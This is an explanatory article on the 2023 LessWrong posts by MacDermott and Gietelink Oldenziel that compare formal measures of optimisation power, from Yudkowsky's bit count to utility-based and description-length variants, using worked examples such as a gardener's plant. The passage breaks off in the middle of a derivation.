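# "Towards Measures of Optimisation": comparing formal definitions of optimisation power

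## The question the post asks and the terms it uses

Optimisation power is a proposed measure of how strongly a person, machine or other process steers events towards outcomes that rank high by some standard. *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a short post by Matt MacDermott and Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, compares several formal definitions of it. They published it on 12 May 2023 on LessWrong, a discussion site with much informal work on AI and decision theory. They asked whether optimisation can be measured in bits, as information is. They tried a definition by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a variant of their own and an approach by John Wentworth, found fault with each, and ended by saying that the search continues.

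The same two authors published a sequel, "Optimisation Measures: Desiderata, Impossibility, Proposals", on 7 August 2023. It states their requirements mathematically, argues that most of them together yield little more than expected utility, and proposes a new measure that Scott Garrabrant suggested.

An audio copy of the first post names only MacDermott, but Gietelink Oldenziel's own list of posts includes both pieces under those dates. According to a footnote in the sequel, "Alexander" wanted the word "yardstick" instead of "measure", and "Matt" vetoed it. They use "measure" in the everyday sense of a standard unit for expressing an amount, not a probability measure. Alex Altair, whose name appears in both posts, is a different person, an outside writer on optimisation whose earlier attempt at a definition they discuss and criticise.

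An interest in agents motivates the project. In a profile for the Future of Life Institute, MacDermott describes his subject as the foundations of goal-directed agency: what goals are, how agents get them and how agents act on them. Altair's draft *Introduction to optimization* argues more broadly that optimisation is a statistical phenomenon that isn't immediately obvious from the laws of physics, yet can determine what happens to the system in which it arises. Anyone who believes this will want to say how much optimisation is happening in a given place and whether one process does more of it than another, but ordinary language gives no way to do so.

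### Information as the model

MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel take hope from the example of Claude Shannon. By their account, "information" was a vague, informal word until Shannon made it a quantity that people can compare across very different settings. In *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), Shannon treated a message as one selection from a set of possible messages. The engineering problem depends on how many messages were possible and how likely each was, and he wrote that the meaning of the message is irrelevant to it.

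Shannon measured information with a logarithm, a choice he credited to Ralph Hartley's work of 1928. The word "information" was therefore not quite as vague before 1948 as the post suggests. A logarithm is practical because adding one relay, a switch with two positions, doubles the number of states a bank of relays can be in and adds exactly 1 to the base-2 logarithm of that number. On a logarithmic scale, two punched cards also hold twice as much information as one, as they should. Shannon took the name of the unit, the bit, from J. W. Tukey. A teletype with 32 equally likely symbols sends 5 bits per symbol, since 2⁵ = 32.

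The same rule works for unequal probabilities. An outcome with probability p(x) carries −log₂ p(x) bits, so an event with a chance of 1/8 carries 3 bits and one with a chance of 1/4 carries 2. If the two events are independent, their probabilities multiply and their bits add, so the chance of both is 1/32 and together they carry 5 bits.

Entropy is the average of this quantity over all the outcomes:

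H(p) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads seven times in eight has an entropy of about 0.54 bits, because its outcome is easier to predict.

Shannon showed that entropy is the only formula, apart from the choice of unit, that meets three modest requirements. The measure must vary continuously with the probabilities. When outcomes are equally likely, it must grow with their number. Splitting one choice into two successive choices must not change the total. For example, three options with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 have an entropy of about 1.46 bits. The same choice can be made by tossing a fair coin to decide whether to take the first option (1 bit) and, if not, choosing between the other two with probabilities 2/3 and 1/3 (0.92 bits, half the time). The total is again about 1.46 bits.

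The sequel's list of requirements follows the example of this theorem, but Shannon said the theorem was in no way necessary to his theory and that the real justification of the definitions lay in their implications. The chief implication is that no code that a receiver can reliably decode uses fewer binary digits per symbol, on average, than the entropy of the source, and that good codes can come as close to that limit as one likes. A measure of optimisation would need a comparable use to justify the analogy with entropy.

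### Actions, outcomes and two distributions

In both posts, someone chooses an action a from a set A, which leads to an outcome x in the outcome space Ω. The chooser is unsure which outcome will result, so each action has a probability distribution over Ω, called the achieved distribution p_a. A second distribution, the default p, describes the outcomes to expect without optimisation.

For example, a gardener has one sickly plant, which can die, survive or thrive. She can leave it alone, water it or spray it with weedkiller.

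| Outcome | Default (left alone) | Watering | Weedkiller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dies | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Survives | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Thrives | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |

MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel let the default stand for beliefs about the outcome either if nobody acts or if somebody takes a default action. These can differ. If the gardener normally waters once a week, the same extra watering will look more impressive compared with no watering than with the usual amount. Every measure in the two posts that compares p_a with p depends on which default is chosen.

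### How far apart two distributions are

Since optimisation changes the probabilities, one natural way to measure it is by the size of that change, which information theory can quantify using codes. Suppose the gardener reports the plant's fate to a friend in binary digits, using a code that suits the default distribution, with 0 for "survives", 10 for "dies" and 11 for "thrives". If she leaves the plant alone, half her reports take one digit and half take two, so the average is 1.5 digits, which is the entropy of the default distribution in bits.

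Now she waters the plant but keeps the old code. "Survives" comes up only a quarter of the time, so the average report takes 1/4 × 1 + 3/4 × 2 = 1.75 digits. This is the cross-entropy of the watering distribution relative to the default, the average cost of encoding draws from one distribution with a code built for another:

H(p_a, p) = −Σ p_a(x) log₂ p(x)

A code designed for the watered plant would have brought the average back to 1.5. The wasted quarter of a bit is the KL divergence (after Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler):

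D(p_a ‖ p) = H(p_a, p) − H(p_a) = Σ p_a(x) log₂ [p_a(x) / p(x)]

It is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise.

The order of the two distributions matters in KL divergence, so it is not a distance in the ordinary sense. Suppose an action raises the probability of success from 1/2 to 7/8. Then D(p_a ‖ p) is 1 − 0.54, or about 0.46 bits, while D(p ‖ p_a) is ½ log₂(4/7) + ½ log₂ 4, or about 0.60 bits. The gap widens as the action gets more reliable. If the action makes success certain, D(p_a ‖ p) is 1 bit but D(p ‖ p_a) is infinite, because a code built for certain success has no codeword for failure, which happens half the time by default. The order therefore has to be specified in any measure of optimisation built from KL divergence, such as Garrabrant's.

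A more basic problem with using KL divergence alone is that it can't distinguish help from harm. In the gardener example, the weedkiller column of the table has the same entropy (1.5 bits) and cross-entropy relative to the default (1.75 bits) as the watering column, so by KL divergence, poisoning the plant and watering it are changes of the same size. Shannon could leave meaning out of his theory without losing anything engineers needed, but a theory of optimisation has to include what the optimiser wants, so the two posts add preferences to the probabilities.

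### Orderings and utilities

A preference ordering only ranks the outcomes, for example by placing thriving above surviving and surviving above dying. A utility function u assigns each outcome a number, and these numbers are meant to give more information than the ranking.

Utilities contain more information than a preference ordering, and this matters when the gardener faces a gamble. Suppose a drastic fertiliser gives a plant even odds of dying or thriving, while without it the plant is certain to survive. If the utilities of dying, surviving and thriving are 0, 1 and 10, using the fertiliser has an expected utility of 5, and playing safe has 1. If the utilities are 0, 9 and 10, the fertiliser still has 5, but playing safe has 9. The outcomes are ranked the same way in both cases, but the better action differs, so the ordering alone doesn't determine what the gardener should do.

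Early in the twentieth century, economists such as Vilfredo Pareto doubted that utility had any real content beyond a ranking of options. According to the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, these ordinalists held that choices are the only secure evidence of utility, and that choosing tea over coffee shows that a person prefers tea but not by how much. In 1926 Frank Ramsey realised that people's choices between gambles could provide this missing information. John von Neumann rediscovered the idea and published a simpler version with Oskar Morgenstern in 1944.

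To apply their method to the gardener, we pick two outcomes that she does not value equally and give them any two numbers, with the higher number for the one she prefers, say 0 for dying and 1 for thriving. Then we look for the gamble between these two that she finds as good as certain survival. If that gamble has a one in five chance of thriving, its expected utility is 1/5, so survival also has a utility of 1/5. We can find the utility of an outcome better than thriving in a similar way. If she is indifferent between certain thriving and an even chance of death or a prize-winning bloom, the bloom has a utility of 2.

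The method works only if her choices are consistent. She must be able to compare any two gambles, and her preferences must not be circular. If she prefers one gamble to a second and the second to a third, she must find some mixture of the first and third better than the second, and some other mixture worse. Swapping one prize in a gamble for another that she likes at least as much must not make the gamble worse to her. The textbook adds the condition that she judge a gamble whose prizes are themselves gambles only by the odds of the final prizes. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that anyone who meets these conditions ranks gambles by the expected value of some utility function. Real people break the conditions in known ways (the Allais paradox is the usual example), so the theorem describes a consistent chooser rather than a typical person.

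The second half of the theorem matters more here. The starting numbers 0 and 1 were arbitrary, and the theorem says that nothing else is. If u represents the gardener's preferences, then so does every function of the form

u′ = αu + β, with α > 0

and no other function does, as long as it too ranks gambles by expected value. Mathematicians call the step from u to u′ a positive affine transformation. It shifts the zero and stretches the unit, as the step from Celsius to Fahrenheit does. The textbook points out that 10 °C is 50 °F and 20 °C is 68 °F, so "twice as hot" means nothing on such scales. Ratios of differences do survive. The step from 10 to 30 °C is twice the step from 10 to 20, and in Fahrenheit the two steps are 36 and 18 degrees.

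Multiplying the gardener's utilities of 0, 1/5 and 1 by 10 and then subtracting 3 gives −3, −1 and 7, which represent the same preferences.

| | Scale 0, 1/5, 1 | Scale −3, −1, 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility, left alone | 0.35 | 0.5 |
| Expected utility, watering | 0.55 | 2.5 |
| Expected utility, weedkiller | 0.30 | 0 |
| Watering divided by default | 1.57 | 5 |
| Watering minus default | 0.2 | 2 |
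| Gain from watering divided by loss from weedkiller | 4 | 4 |

The factor by which watering improves her prospects, 1.57 or 5, depends on the scale chosen for her utilities, and so does the size of the gain in utility units. Only the last row reflects her preferences alone. Subtracting one utility from another removes the constant β, and dividing one difference by another removes α, which is why MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel write that "only ratios of differences in utility are real". They regard any definition of optimisation power that changes with α or β as very questionable.

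### What the authors want from a measure

The first post ends with three wishes for a measure of optimisation. One is that it should use the utilities of outcomes, not just their ordering. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel argue that achieving the second best of three outcomes should count for more if it is nearly as good as the best than if it is barely better than the worst. In the gardener example, ensuring that the plant survives would earn more credit if the three outcomes had utilities of 0, 9 and 10 than if they had utilities of 0, 1 and 10, though the ordering is the same.

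They also want the measure to stay put under positive affine transformations, for the reason just given.

The remaining wish is that the measure should not be too sensitive to strange things such as the utility of the worst outcome. This matters once one tries to satisfy the other two wishes, because removing an arbitrary zero takes a reference point from within the problem, and the worst outcome is the obvious candidate. For instance, one might measure all utility from the plant's death and divide the expected utility of watering by that of the default. The ratio is 1.57 on either scale, so the arbitrary zero and unit no longer matter. But suppose one adds a fourth outcome, in which a meteorite flattens the whole garden, with a utility of −1,000 on the first scale and a probability of zero whatever the gardener does. Measured from this new worst outcome, the expected utilities are 1,000.55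 and 1,000.35, and their ratio is 1.0002. By this measure, watering the plant now achieves almost nothing, although the plant's chances have not changed.

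## Yudkowsky's measure: the chance of doing as well by default

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong, proposed his measure in two posts of 2008. The earlier, Yudkowsky's *Optimization* (2008), starts from a Toyota Corolla. Of all the ways to arrange the car's roughly 10²⁹ atoms, only a minute fraction would make a vehicle of any kind, and nearly every reshuffling of the parts in its air conditioner would leave the driver worse off. So the designers hit a small target in a very large space, and Yudkowsky measures their optimisation power by how small it was. Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) repeats the recipe. Count the outcomes at least as good as the one achieved, divide by the number of all outcomes, and take minus the base-2 logarithm:

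OP(x) = −log₂ (outcomes at least as good as x / all outcomes)

The second best of eight outcomes scores −log₂(2/8), which is 2 bits. The best scores 3 bits and the worst scores 0. A result that only one outcome in a million can match scores about 20 bits.

The preference ordering has to come from somewhere other than the result. Any string of 30 coin flips would score 30 bits for a mind that wanted exactly that string, and Yudkowsky asks how anyone could know that no such mind was at work. His test is whether describing the mind's wants and power shortens the description of what happens. Naming the desired string takes as many bits as reporting the flips, so it doesn't shorten the description. A preference for winning at chess takes few words to state and helps predict the results of many games.

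### From counting to default probability

Counting works only if there is one natural way to list the outcomes. For the gardener's plant, thriving is the best of three outcomes, which gives 1.58 bits. If she lists death by frost and death by drought separately, thriving becomes the best of four and scores 2 bits, although nothing about the plant has changed. In June 2012, Stuart Armstrong, another writer on AI risk, developed a clearer example from a point made by Tim Tyler. A machine has to print a whole number, the smaller the better, and it prints 0. If the printer has room for ten digits, printing 0 scores 33 bits. With room for twenty, it scores 66, though the task is no harder.

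MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel replace the count with the default distribution:

OP(x) = −log₂ Σ p(x′), summing over every x′ at least as good as x

The sum is the probability of doing at least this well by default. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* makes this change because nobody can count an infinite outcome space. The change also fixes the double counting of deaths, because splitting an outcome in two splits its probability as well. The printer example remains a problem if the default is a random number. The change is smaller than it looks, because Yudkowsky had already allowed any measure on the outcomes, and *Measuring Optimization Power* describes that measure as a prior for what happens without optimisation.

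To score an action, they average the scores of its possible outcomes:

OP(a) = Σ p_a(x) OP(x)

By default, the plant has a 1/4 chance of thriving and a 3/4 chance of at least surviving, so thriving scores 2 bits, surviving 0.42 bits and dying 0.

| Action | Dies (0 bits) | Survives (0.42 bits) | Thrives (2 bits) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0.71 |
| Watering | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1.10 |
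| Weedkiller | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0.60 |

KL divergence gave watering and weedkiller the same value, while this measure puts them on opposite sides of leaving the plant alone.

MacDermott gave a simpler example in the comments on the post. Someone builds a robot to tidy a room, believing with probability 2047/2048 that the room would otherwise be untidy. The robot tidies the room and scores 11 bits, because the default probability of a tidy room was 1/2048. A robot that fails one time in ten would average 9.9 bits, because an untidy room scores 0 bits.

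Shannon's bits add up over independent events, and Armstrong thought that bits of optimisation did too. A process that hits a quarter of one space and an eighth of another would hit 1/32 of the two combined, for 2 + 3 = 5 bits. This holds only if a joint result must be at least as good in both parts to count as at least as good overall. Suppose each space has eight equally likely outcomes with utilities from 0 to 7, the utilities add, and the process gets 6 in one and 7 in the other. Three of the 64 pairs total 13 or more, so the joint result scores only 4.4 bits. Bits are lost for the same reason in an example from Altair's draft, where more heads are better. Three heads in three flips score 3 bits, but two heads score only 1, because half of the eight possible sequences have at least two heads.

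### The score of doing nothing

In the table, leaving the plant alone scores 0.71 bits, even though that is the default. Outcomes decided by chance also score above zero on average, although nobody has optimised anything. If a random draw picks one of eight equally likely outcomes, the possible scores from best to worst are 3, 2, 1.42, 1, 0.68, 0.42, 0.19 and 0 bits, with an average of 1.09 bits. Subtracting the same constant in every case would not fix this, because the average is half a bit for a coin flip and rises towards 1.44 bits as the outcomes become more numerous and each less likely.

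In a footnote to his draft, Altair remarks that a middling state scores one bit, whereas he would expect it to score zero and the worst state to score below zero. He compares this to voltage, which is meaningful only between two points, and prefers to work with the difference between two states' scores. Actions can be treated the same way, by subtracting the default's own average score. Watering then scores +0.40 bits and weedkiller −0.10, while the robot's score barely changes because its untended room averages about 0.005 bits. The first post doesn't subtract this average, so its figures for weak or unreliable actions include a good deal of luck.

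### Whose default?

The robot's 11 bits depend on what someone believes would happen in the room without the robot. Garrett Baker, a commenter on the post, was wary of this because he thought it implied that learning more about an agent's inner workings makes its output less optimised. He thought it also implied that someone who writes an optimisation algorithm, and so knows where it will end up, has not written an optimiser.

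Altair replied that the relevant surprise is how surprising the result would be if there were no optimiser, which a person who knows all about the robot can still work out. Baker objected that a person who knew everything would never be surprised, and he thought defining optimisation by an observer's probabilities was as strange as defining "atom" that way. Altair answered that the bits measure optimisation but don't define it, just as length measures an object without defining what an object is. He defines optimisation as the movement of a system's state up an ordering.

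MacDermott replied with the example of the robot. The 11 bits come from a comparison with a world that lacks the robot, not from doubt about the robot itself. The score rises with confidence that the room would stay untidy without it. Instead of imagining that world, one can run a controlled experiment by setting up the same messy room twice and putting the robot in only one of them.

This refutes the claim that knowledge drives the score to zero, but part of Baker's worry remains. Someone who knows everything about a deterministic world knows whether the untended room will be tidy. The robot's score is 0 if it will be and infinite if it won't. MacDermott excludes probabilities of zero, as Bayesians usually do, but then the difference between 11 bits and 12 reflects only how much doubt the observer has left. The experiment has the same problem, because two rooms that match in every detail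 would behave alike every time. To get a frequency of 1 in 2048, somebody must decide which details may vary.

Altair accepts this dependence. In one of his examples, a rocket carries samples home from another planet. The baseline could assign equal probability to every position between the two planets, every outcome that releases the fuel's energy, or every orbit with that energy that passes through the launch site. Each choice gives a different number of bits, and Altair concludes in the draft that the right baseline depends on what a person wants to measure against.

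Yudkowsky wrote that highly optimised events are strong evidence for optimisers, and a commenter compared this with a familiar misuse of p-values. To judge from the score whether an optimiser exists, one also needs the probability of the actual result if it does. Suppose any optimiser that might be present would achieve at least 100 bits. A 10-bit result then counts against an optimiser, even though a result that good would occur by chance only once in 1,024 tries.

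Abram Demski's *Meaning & Agency* (2023) raises a different difficulty, using Yudkowsky's example of a friend driving him to the airport in an unfamiliar city. Yudkowsky can predict the arrival but not the turns. The natural baseline is a car that turns at random at each junction, and the friend scores well against it. But Yudkowsky expects the friend to reach the airport whatever the turns, so to construct this baseline he has to forget that the friend is an agent while keeping everything else he knows. Demski suspects that a general procedure for doing this would need an "agency detector". If so, the measure can be used to check a suspected agent, but not to find agents in the first place. Armstrong had met a version of the problem in 2012. A complete description of an outcome includes whether the optimiser exists, so the worlds with it and the worlds without it share no outcomes, and one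 must leave some detail out of the descriptions before comparing them.

MacDermott's experiment avoids the forgetting when the optimiser is a separate object that someone can remove. It doesn't help with natural selection, which isn't a separate object, and even a clean removal can mislead. *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization* describes a player who tries hard to win a game while a stronger player, Shin, is ready to take over. If Shin would have won 99 times in 100, the player's win scores about a hundredth of a bit. One reply was that a player who cares only about the side's victory really is optimising badly by not letting Shin play, while a player who wants to win unaided has a different goal, by which the win may score highly. The other option is to choose whether Shin belongs in the baseline. *Preliminary Thoughts on Quantifying Optimisation* recommends including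 in the baseline any optimisers whose effects one wants to screen off. That makes the measure usable, but it requires deciding in advance which optimisers get credit for the outcome.

### Effort and difficulty

The formula has no term for time, computing power or ingenuity. In the discussion of Armstrong's *How to measure optimisation power* (2012), one critic complained that exhaustive search therefore gets the highest score, despite being the crudest method. Another participant answered that the score depends on the outcome, so an AI that is still searching when someone destroys it after a year has achieved nothing and scores zero. Time and computing power therefore affect the score only when they change the outcome.

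A commenter in that discussion illustrated the point with two puzzles. One is to find the number that, added to a given number, makes a given total. The other is to choose which variables in a long logical formula to set to true and which to false so that the whole formula comes out as required. If the puzzles are set up so that a random guess has the same chance of solving either, say one in a million, both solutions score about 20 bits. But the first puzzle needs only subtraction, while nobody knows a fast method that works for every case of the second.

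In June 2012 Armstrong observed that an idiot king has more optimisation power than a brilliant peasant, and thought this was correct for a measure of what a system can actually do. He was less happy that a system that wants to compose a brilliant sonnet scores higher than an identical one that wants to compose it in the Andromeda galaxy, though the second may well be more dangerous. In 2023 a commenter imagined two buttons, one that brings about the best possible world and one that delivers a taco. Pressing either takes the same effort, but the scores differ enormously. The commenter added that a taco is easy to get in Berkeley and hard to get in a desert.

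A default distribution handles some of these cases. Tacos are rarer by default in the desert, so getting one there scores more. If the default is a random press of one of the two buttons, reaching the best possible world scores only 1 bit. But as the same commenter pointed out, a default that makes harder outcomes less probable already contains most of what a theory of difficulty would have to explain.

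Yudkowsky distinguishes optimisation power from both intelligence and impressiveness. In *Optimization*, he suggests dividing the bits of optimisation by the resources used, and calls the result intelligence. That is why he can describe evolution as stupid even though no engineer could build a butterfly. Impressiveness depends on what people give credit for. They would give Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer, no more credit for all its victories together than for the work of writing the program, whereas the measure of optimisation power counts each victory separately. People also give little credit for a solution they find obvious, even if a chimpanzee would find it hard. He concludes that a measure of impressiveness would have to include a good deal of information about human beings, and he doesn't try to supply one.

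The word "power" causes some of the confusion. A machine that always solves a puzzle with eight equally likely states scores 3 bits. If it solves two such puzzles it scores 6 bits, but it would be odd to say it has become twice as strong. *Preliminary Thoughts on Quantifying Optimisation* compares the quantity to work in physics, which is force times distance. On that reading, two puzzles should score 6 bits. Dovetail's *Optimization*, a page of definitions from Altair's research group, uses "optimisation power" only for optimisation per unit of time. By that definition, a machine that works at a steady speed has the same power however many puzzles it gets.

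### Whether an ordering is enough

Since the formula uses only the ranking of outcomes, a small improvement and a huge one can score the same. Gietelink Oldenziel said in the comments that this was half the reason for the project. Armstrong argued in his May 2012 post that an AI is nothing to fear if its solution is ten thousand bits harder to find than the human one but barely better. A commenter defended the measure. If half of all solutions to a problem achieve at least 0.99 of the possible value, one bit of optimisation is enough to get one of them, and another hundred bits can add almost nothing. On this view, the bits correctly measure how far the search went, even though there was little left to gain. This is a fair defence of bits as a measure of rarity, but not as a measure of benefit.

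Averaging over uncertain outcomes makes the problem worse. Suppose the gardener's drastic fertiliser gives even odds of dying and thriving, and the alternative is certain survival. By the scores in the table, the fertiliser averages 1 bit and survival 0.42, so the fertiliser scores higher whatever the gardener's utilities are. But if dying, surviving and thriving have utilities of 0, 9 and 10, certain survival is the better choice. Armstrong found the same fault in 2012. Among eight equally likely outcomes, even odds of the best and the fourth best average 2 bits, the same score as the second best. If the best outcome is worth ten trillion and the others single digits, the gamble is far better than the second best, yet their scores are equal. The scores are still equal if the second best is worth nearly ten trillion too, which makes the gamble far worse.

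Yudkowsky recognised that comparing gambles requires utilities. In both posts, he ranks the possible plans by expected utility and measures the share that do at least as well as the chosen one. Watering is the best of the gardener's three plans, so it scores 1.58 bits, and changing the scale of her utilities doesn't affect the score. This version ranks gambles correctly, unlike the average that MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel use. But it has the earlier problem with counting, now applied to plans. If the shed holds ten brands of weedkiller, watering becomes the best of twelve plans and scores 3.58 bits.

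Altair doesn't consider the missing utilities a defect. He holds that optimisation is movement up an ordering, and that only agents need utilities, because they have to choose between actions with uncertain results, as the gardener does with the fertiliser. Neither gradient descent, which trains neural networks by repeatedly adjusting them to reduce their error, nor natural selection makes such choices. MacDermott wasn't sure about this distinction. He suggested that if a ball rolling downhill gets stuck in a large hole twice as often as in a medium one, those frequencies might supply something like utilities for the ball, though he admitted that then using them to judge the ball's performance would be a bit circular. Altair replied that he works only with deterministic systems, which follow a single path, so "how often" has no meaning in them.

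That reply only justifies scoring a single outcome by its rank. The post also scores actions whose outcomes are uncertain, and Altair himself says utilities become necessary in that case.

In May 2024 a participant in AI Safety Camp, a research programme in which Altair was leading a team, extended the criticism, arguing that even in a deterministic world, an ordering of states doesn't determine when to measure. One process may reach a high state early and then slip back, while another climbs slowly and stays high. Averaging ranks over time requires turning them into numbers first, so with only an ordering, one must choose a moment or take the best, worst or median state along the way. One reader replied that only the later state matters, since anything worth keeping from earlier states, such as a memory, is still part of it.

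An ordering of states is not enough to compare agents whose outcomes depend on chance. The critic compared an agent that gets the best or the third best state with equal probability and an agent that gets the second best 99% of the time and the fourth best otherwise. Converting ranks into bits gives an answer, but it depends on the default distribution. If there are just four states and they are equally likely by default, the first agent averages 1.21 bits and the second 0.99. If the default probabilities are 1/2, 1/8, 1/4 and 1/8 from best to worst, the first averages 0.60 and the second 0.67. The comparison reverses because beliefs about what would have happened by default have changed, even though preferences have not. The critic also pointed out that once the ranks are numbers to be averaged or summed, finding the best agent becomes ordinary reward maximisation, which casts doubt on the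 usefulness of a purely ordinal notion.

Altair's group, Dovetail, still starts from an ordering of states. It defines an optimising system as one whose path goes up a given ordering, and its basic measures of the system's strength are how far up the path goes and for how long. Strength can be measured in bits once the states have probabilities. Dovetail uses expected utility only for systems that contain an optimiser, meaning a distinct region responsible for the movement, and uses it alongside robustness and the ability to take on a new goal.

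## Measures that use the size of utility differences

Under Yudkowsky's measure, the gardener gets the same score for ensuring that her plant survives, the second best of three outcomes, whether survival is nearly as good as thriving or barely better than death. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel wanted a measure that scores these cases differently. The obvious way to do this is to put the utilities into the formula, but the score must not depend on the arbitrary choice of zero and unit for utility.

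### Altair's rate of growth

Alex Altair made an early attempt at such a measure in *mathematical measures of optimization power* (2012), long before he came to see optimisation as movement up an ordering. He imagined two optimisers that achieved the same utility and had the same default chance of doing at least that well. A measure based only on the ranking of outcomes would score them equally. But if one of them could have reached much better worlds, its result is less impressive because it missed more, and if much worse worlds were possible for one of them, its result is more impressive because it avoided more.

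Altair therefore worked with expected utility (EU) and its rate of change over time (EU′). He wanted the score to be positive when expected utility rises and negative when it falls. He also wanted a constant positive score to mean exponential growth, because he thought it natural for optimisers to improve themselves and get better and better returns. EU′ alone doesn't meet the second condition, since a constant rate gives growth in a straight line. EU′/EU does, but it gives a positive score when expected utility is negative and falling. He tentatively settled on

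OP = EU′ / |EU|

Multiplying all utilities by a positive number leaves this measure unchanged, but adding a constant doesn't. A rise from 10 to 12 in one unit of time scores 0.2 relative to the starting value. If we add 90 to every utility, the same rise goes from 100 to 102 and scores 0.02. The sequel adapts the formula to single actions by dividing the gain in expected utility by the absolute value of the default's expected utility. Watering scores 0.57 on the gardener's scale of 0, 1/5 and 1, but 4 on the equivalent scale of −3, −1 and 7.

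Altair knew that his formula needed a fixed zero, and argued that one exists. He took having no resources as the natural zero, because an optimiser without any can't do anything, and thought that any optimiser that exists should expect a positive utility. A commenter replied that Altair was confusing the utility of the present world with the resources for improving future ones. The commenter also rejected the demand for exponential growth, arguing that utility grows exponentially only if optimisation power itself is growing.

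Another commenter, AlexMennen, suggested a measure that needs no fixed zero. It is the expected utility of the chosen action minus the average expected utility of all the available actions, divided by the standard deviation of those expected utilities. Watering scores 1.39 on both of the gardener's scales. But the score depends on how she lists her options. If the shed holds ten equally harmful brands of weedkiller instead of one, watering scores 3.25.

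Altair also objected to using random choice as the baseline. He pointed out that a car with random controls jerks about and hits things, while a car with no capability stays still. His critic replied that a car driven with zero intelligence is exactly one whose controls are being fiddled with blindly. They disagreed about what the default should be, which a better formula wouldn't have settled.

### Counting utility from the worst outcome

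MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel's own proposal starts from Yudkowsky's question of how much default probability lies on outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. They ask instead how much of the default expected utility comes from those outcomes. To remove the arbitrary zero, they measure every utility from that of the worst outcome, x_w:

OP(x) = −log₂ [ Σ p(x′)(u(x′) − u(x_w)) over every x′ at least as good as x / Σ p(x′)(u(x′) − u(x_w)) over all x′ ]

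Positive affine transformations leave this score unchanged, but the formula fails in the case that motivated it. When the second best of three outcomes occurs, the upper sum includes the best and second best. The lower sum also includes the worst, which adds nothing because utility is measured from the worst outcome. The two sums are equal, so the second best always scores 0 bits, whether it is nearly as good as the best or barely better than the worst.

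The best outcome does get a positive score, but the score falls as that outcome's utility rises further above the others, when it should rise. This happens because the best outcome then accounts for a larger share of the default expected utility, and a larger share gives a lower score. If the three outcomes are equally likely by default and have utilities of 0, 9 and 10, the best accounts for 10/19 of the default expected utility and scores 0.93 bits. With utilities of 0, 1 and 10, it accounts for 10/11 and scores 0.14 bits.

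The problem remains with a longer list of outcomes. With four equally likely outcomes worth 0, 1, 9 and 10, the second best scores 0.07 bits. If its utility drops from 9 to 2, its score rises to 0.12 bits. An outcome's own utility is part of the share, so raising that utility without changing the outcome's rank lowers its score.

For the gardener, with utilities of 0, 1/5 and 1, only thriving has a nonzero score, which is 0.49 bits. Watering averages 0.24 bits, and leaving the plant alone averages 0.12. Weedkiller also averages 0.12, even though it doubles the risk of death, because it leaves the chance of thriving at 1/4 and survival scores zero.

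The two posts reject the formula for a different reason. They argue that adding an impossible outcome with a hugely negative utility would make the score arbitrarily low, because nearly all the default utility above the minimum would then come from avoiding that outcome. Avoiding it is certain anyway, so the optimiser would get no credit. They are right about where the default utility would come from, but the score would not become arbitrarily low. Suppose three outcomes are equally likely by default and have utilities of 0, 1 and 2.

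| Impossible outcome added | Score of the outcome worth 1 | Score of the outcome worth 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.58 |
| Utility −10 | 0.52 | 1.46 |
| Utility −1,000 | 0.58 | 1.58 |
| Yudkowsky's measure, for comparison | 0.58 | 1.58 |

The scores rise towards Yudkowsky's, and this happens in general. Let P be the default probability of doing at least as well as x, A the average default utility of the outcomes at least as good as x, and B the average default utility of all outcomes. If the worst outcome is impossible and has a utility of −M, the fraction inside the logarithm is

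P × (A + M) / (B + M)

A is never smaller than B, so as M grows, (A + M)/(B + M) falls towards 1 and the score rises towards −log₂ P. Adding a large enough M to every utility makes the ratio between any two of them close to 1, so each outcome's share of the total is close to its default probability.

The worst-outcome formula therefore does depend on an impossible outcome, but in the opposite direction to the one both posts claim. Their argument does apply to the simple ratio of expected utilities, which the impossible meteorite brought down almost to 1. In the worst-outcome formula, a very good outcome, rather than a very bad one, can bring the score close to zero. If three equally likely outcomes are worth 0, 1 and 1,000,000, achieving the best one scores about a millionth of a bit.

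Commenters on the first post suggested other repairs. One was to measure utility from the status quo instead of from the worst outcome. If the status quo means the default's expected utility, the formula divides by zero, because gains and losses around an average cancel out in the denominator. Any other fixed reference point allows negative sums, which can leave the logarithm undefined.

A second suggestion was to measure the probability that the default produces a utility at least as high as the action's expected utility. If default utilities follow a normal curve and the action raises expected utility by one standard deviation, that probability is about 0.16, which gives 2.7 bits. This measure matches Yudkowsky's definition only when the action's outcome is certain, but the commenter dropped the idea after being told that the two were the same.

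The two measures differ for gambles. If dying, surviving and thriving have utilities of 0, 9 and 10, the fertiliser that gives even odds of dying and thriving has an expected utility of 5. The default reaches 5 or more three times in four, so the suggestion gives the fertiliser 0.42 bits, the same as certain survival, while averaging Yudkowsky's bits gives it 1 bit. The suggestion therefore never scores a worse gamble above a better one, though it sometimes gives them the same score. It also fails the motivating case, because certain survival scores 0.42 bits whatever its utility, as long as that utility stays between the other two.

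### Utilities as code lengths

One commenter doubted that bits and utilities could be combined, because the utilities of possible outcomes can have any distribution. In *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* (2021), John Wentworth had found a combination that works for any utility function on a finite set of outcomes. He treats building a house as making the world easier to describe in a code that has short descriptions for worlds with a house and long ones for worlds with only piles of lumber.

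To construct such a code, we turn the utilities into probabilities with a softmax distribution. In base 2, which MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel use, it is

q(x) = 2^u(x) / Z, where Z = Σ 2^u(x′)

An outcome's ideal code length is minus the logarithm of its probability:

−log₂ q(x) = log₂ Z − u(x)

Each extra unit of utility therefore shortens the description by one bit. Averaging over the outcomes of an action gives the cross-entropy:

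H(p_a, q) = log₂ Z − E[u], so −H(p_a, q) = E[u] − log₂ Z

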